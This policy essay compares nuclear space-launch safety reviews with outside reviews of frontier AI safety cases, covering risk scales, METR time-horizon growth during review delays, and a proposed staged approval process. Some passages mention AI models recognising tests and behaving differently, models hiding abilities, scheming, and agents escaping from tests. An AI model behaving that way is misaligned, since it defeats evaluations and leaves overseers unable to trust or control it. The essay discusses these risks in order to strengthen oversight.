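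One way to address this is to measure deaths and financial losses instead of abilities. The federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that it run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could put very different disasters on one scale. It would probably do less to establish how likely they are, because neither terrorism nor AI misbehavior occurs at a steady, known rate.

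Officials would still have to choose a limit on acceptable risk. Buhl and colleagues describe a common scheme with three zones: risks too high to accept, risks low enough to need no further work, and risks in between, which the operator must reduce as far as is reasonable. They also mention a comparative standard, under which a self-driving car, for example, must be at least as safe as a human driver. That standard could work for a model that takes over one well-defined job, but a general-purpose model could cause accidents that no single person could, so there would be nobody to compare it with.

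### A reactor behaves the same in a test

Some AI models can recognize when they are being tested, so a good result may only show how a model behaves when it recognizes a test. Sandia's engineers did not have this problem when they slammed steel into a fuel capsule, though they did have to worry about whether the test was realistic.

A model that can tell when it is being tested weakens the best argument for a second laboratory. A separate tester can correct for a developer's bad instruments or lack of interest in awkward results, as Sandia did, but not for a model that recognizes both testers. The problem may grow, because situational awareness and some of the skills behind deception make a model more useful. As Barrett and colleagues note, the developer will be working to add many of the abilities that could undermine its own safety case.

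Reactor designers faced a similar conflict, since the chain reaction that could hurt people was also what the reactor was built to produce. On SNAP-10A, they kept the reactor off until it reached a high orbit. An AI developer could likewise restrict what a model can access, then test the restrictions instead of the model's intentions. A person can play the misbehaving model in such a test, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic, so testers don't have to wonder whether the attacker is holding back because it is being tested. However, a person may miss attacks that a model would find.

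Reviewers can also look for evidence the model cannot easily influence, such as its training records. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to rely more and more on an understanding of how models work inside, but even the developers lack that understanding. Barrett and colleagues suggest a more practical step for now: a safety case should specify in advance what observed behavior would invalidate it. Reviewers would then know what to watch for after they approve a model.

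### Launches are rare and mostly public

The United States launched 32 nuclear missions in six decades, or about one every two years, and most had government sponsors. A delay could make a mission miss its launch window, but it did not usually let a rival take the market. AI companies compete directly with each other and release new models every few months. METR alone examined three versions of Claude Mythos between June and November 2026.

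Competition leaves reviewers with less time and can make safety work counterproductive. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The danger is particularly high when competitors are closely matched. A favorable review could have the same effect if it persuaded a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

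Only a handful of companies build frontier models. Buhl and colleagues think this makes prompt and thorough reviews more likely and that the companies can afford them, but they are less sure that the number of companies will stay small.

Reviewers could also reuse earlier work. A launch sponsor can ask the board for an early review of the power source, which informs the later review of the mission but does not replace it. An AI developer could submit its monitoring and security measures for review once, then submit only the changes for each new model. As with reused launch analyses, reviewers would have to check that the old assumptions still held, because monitoring that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for a more capable one.

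### Can anyone undo a release?

A failed launch, like the publication of a model's weights, is hard to undo. Nobody could collect the plutonium that SNAP-9A scattered through the atmosphere, and nobody has recovered the generator that Apollo 13 dropped into the Pacific.

A launch spreads its plutonium fuel only if something goes wrong, whereas publishing weights is irreversible even when everything goes to plan. The amount of plutonium on board is also limited, and it thins out as it spreads. People can copy weights any number of times, strip out the safeguards and train the model further. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who find no direct nuclear parallel for the danger of releasing weights.

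A model that runs only on its developer's computers is easier to take back than a launched rocket. The company can shut it off for everyone, though this will not reverse a cyberattack or recover stolen weights. A release review should take advantage of this by letting a developer offer a model online first, see how people use it, and publish the weights only after a second, stricter review. That second review would have to assume that users will disable every safeguard they can and improve the model in ways the developer did not try. The delay would hurt companies whose main product is a downloadable model, because models lose their lead quickly.

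### How far does AI move during a review?

From Cassini on, the whole launch process took an average of 6.5 years, while the outside review of DeepMind's scheming case took three months. METR's measure of AI progress, the time horizon, gives a rough sense of what those delays would mean for AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

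At a constant rate, time horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months.

| Period | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first draft on Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 weeks | 0.13 | 1.1 times |
| The European code's example period for outside testing | 20 business days | 0.26 | 1.2 times |
| The outside review of DeepMind's case | 3 months | 0.83 | 1.8 times |
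| From the launch board's report to the launch | 6 to 12 months | 1.7 to 3.3 | 3.2 to 10 times |
| The average launch process | 6.5 years | 21.7 | 3.3 million times |

This calculation is not a forecast. By November, the best public models had reached tasks that would take a person about 27 hours. Multiplying that by 3.3 million gives a task that would take a person more than 10,000 years of nonstop work, which has no clear meaning.

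Small errors in the rate also compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every alternative method tried. If a doubling time of 3.6 months is off by 10 percent, the growth factor over three months is still between 1.7 and 1.9, but over 6.5 years it ranges from about 850,000 to about 18 million.

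A time horizon 1.8 times as long does not make a model 1.8 times as capable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The time horizon is an even weaker guide to danger, since a model could become much better at programming without becoming more likely to do harm.

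A model does not improve during review unless the developer changes it or the tools around it. A slow review can therefore still be accurate about the version examined. But by the time it ends, rivals will have improved their own models, and the developer may be using a better model in-house that no reviewer has seen.

The 6.5 years and the three months also cover different work. The longer period includes writing the safety analysis and the environmental statement, while DeepMind's reviewers started with a finished document and worked on it part-time. Working full time, the same six people could have finished in about three weeks, and AI time horizons would grow by about 14 percent over that period. To keep the growth below a quarter, reviewers would have to finish within about five weeks. The full launch timetable is far too slow for AI releases, but a review of a finished safety case could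 be fast enough.

### Is a safety case the right document?

Some critics think safety cases give false assurance because they are hard to write and review well. A developer arguing that a system is safe tends to notice the evidence that it is. People can also mistake a long document for a careful one, as they did with the Nimrod aircraft's safety case.

The main alternative to a safety case is a list of specific rules. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that rules have advantages. Rules are usually public, and it is fairly clear whether a company has followed them. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and whether it passes depends on the reviewer's judgment. A weak case could pass, and a regulator could more easily do favors for companies.

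Fixed rules can have loopholes, go out of date and give companies no reason to do more than the minimum. Buhl and colleagues conclude that safety cases suit frontier AI better because the technology changes quickly and developers have most of the expertise. They would add fixed rules for well-understood dangers, and turn the best practices from safety cases into rules for later models of similar ability.

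A regulator that relies on developers to explain what is safe may never build enough expertise of its own to disagree with them. Buhl and colleagues list this among the risks. Asking the regulator to run some of its own tests would help, because its staff would have to learn how the models behave.

Cotra's objection is harder to answer, because a reviewer cannot properly check a safety case when nobody has settled how to measure the risk. Buhl and colleagues want developers to write safety cases anyway, because doing so will improve the methods, but they warn officials not to rely on the cases until the methods are more robust. Until then, a safety case is better grounds for refusing a release than for approving one. A serious flaw in the argument is a good reason to wait, but reviewers may find no flaws only because they did not know where to look.

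Barrett and colleagues' experience supports this. Their search for defeaters was productive, but when they tried to weigh the evidence with a formal theory of confirmation, the results were not directly useful.

### Taking a model through a launch-style gate

Suppose a company plans a model that it expects to be much better than its last one at programming and biology. Staff will use the model first, then customers will use it online. A safety review based on the launch process would start before the company trained the model.

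Somebody would first have to assign the model to a risk tier. Before training, the best available guide is the amount of computing the company plans to use. The European Union already uses this measure to presume systemic risk. Tests of the finished model could later move it to a higher tier. Companies have their own thresholds for this, and the US government has a classified one for hacking. A review would still need a public scale that covers all the main dangers, and somebody other than the developer to place the model on it.

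If the model looked likely to reach the top tier, the company would write a preliminary report before training, describing the harms that worried it, the data it planned to leave out and the results that would make it stop. Buhl and colleagues recommend sketching a safety case this early because it can show which safeguards to build into the model. They note that nuclear regulators commonly give feedback on early drafts. Developers who follow the European code already assess risks throughout development, but no rule in Europe or the United States requires them to show a safety case to an outside reviewer before training.

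The company would update the report before staff started using the model, to cover which teams had access, what the model could reach and who was watching it. It would also need to finish the report before running dangerous tests, because agents have escaped from tests. The space nuclear program set a precedent here too, when engineers ran early tests of the NERVA rocket engine partly to make later tests safe.

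Google requires a safety case before high-risk internal use of a model that can automate AI research, and California collects summaries of the risks from internal use. But no outside reviewer can delay internal use.

The final report would come before release. Launch sponsors finished their final reports about a year before launch, which is too long for AI. Four weeks might be enough for reviewers who had already read the two earlier reports, and they would then do most of their work while the company was training and testing the model. The final report would cover one fixed version of the model, including its tools and safeguards, and specify when the approval would lapse.

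Developers already write much of this down, but often too late for a review before release. The European AI Office may not receive a report until the day of release, and Anthropic's required outside reviews can start after executives have signed off. A developer would also have to stop changing the model during the review, or tell the reviewers what it had changed.

The reviewers would then run their own tests. The 1960s are a better guide for this than the current launch rules. The launch board's example limit of 20 hours for a calculation may be enough when reviewers can compare a sponsor's reasoning with known physics. AI reviewers need something closer to Sandia's laboratory, with its own budget and enough access to study the model's reasoning and internal activity. METR and government testers have the skills to do much of this and have worked with unreleased models, but outside the European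 code, their access mostly depends on the developer's goodwill.

If a member of the launch board disagrees with the others, their minority report goes to the White House. METR can publish its disagreements with Anthropic, for example over whether a model is hiding an ability, sometimes with redactions, but nobody with the power to stop a release has to read them first. A company could easily fix this by promising to give any written dissent to its own board before deciding on a release.

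Finally, a named person would have to accept the risk. For the riskiest civilian government launches, the White House makes that decision instead of the agency that wants to launch. Anthropic already names the executives who approve its risk reports, but they work for the developer, and no Western government has given any official the job of deciding whether to accept the risk of an AI release.

An approval would cover only the version and the uses that the reviewers had examined. The model would need another review if it were given a powerful new tool, if a way around its safeguards became widely shared, or if the developer planned to publish its weights. Under the European code, developers are already asked to state when their justification for a release would no longer hold, but it is largely up to them to notice when that has happened.
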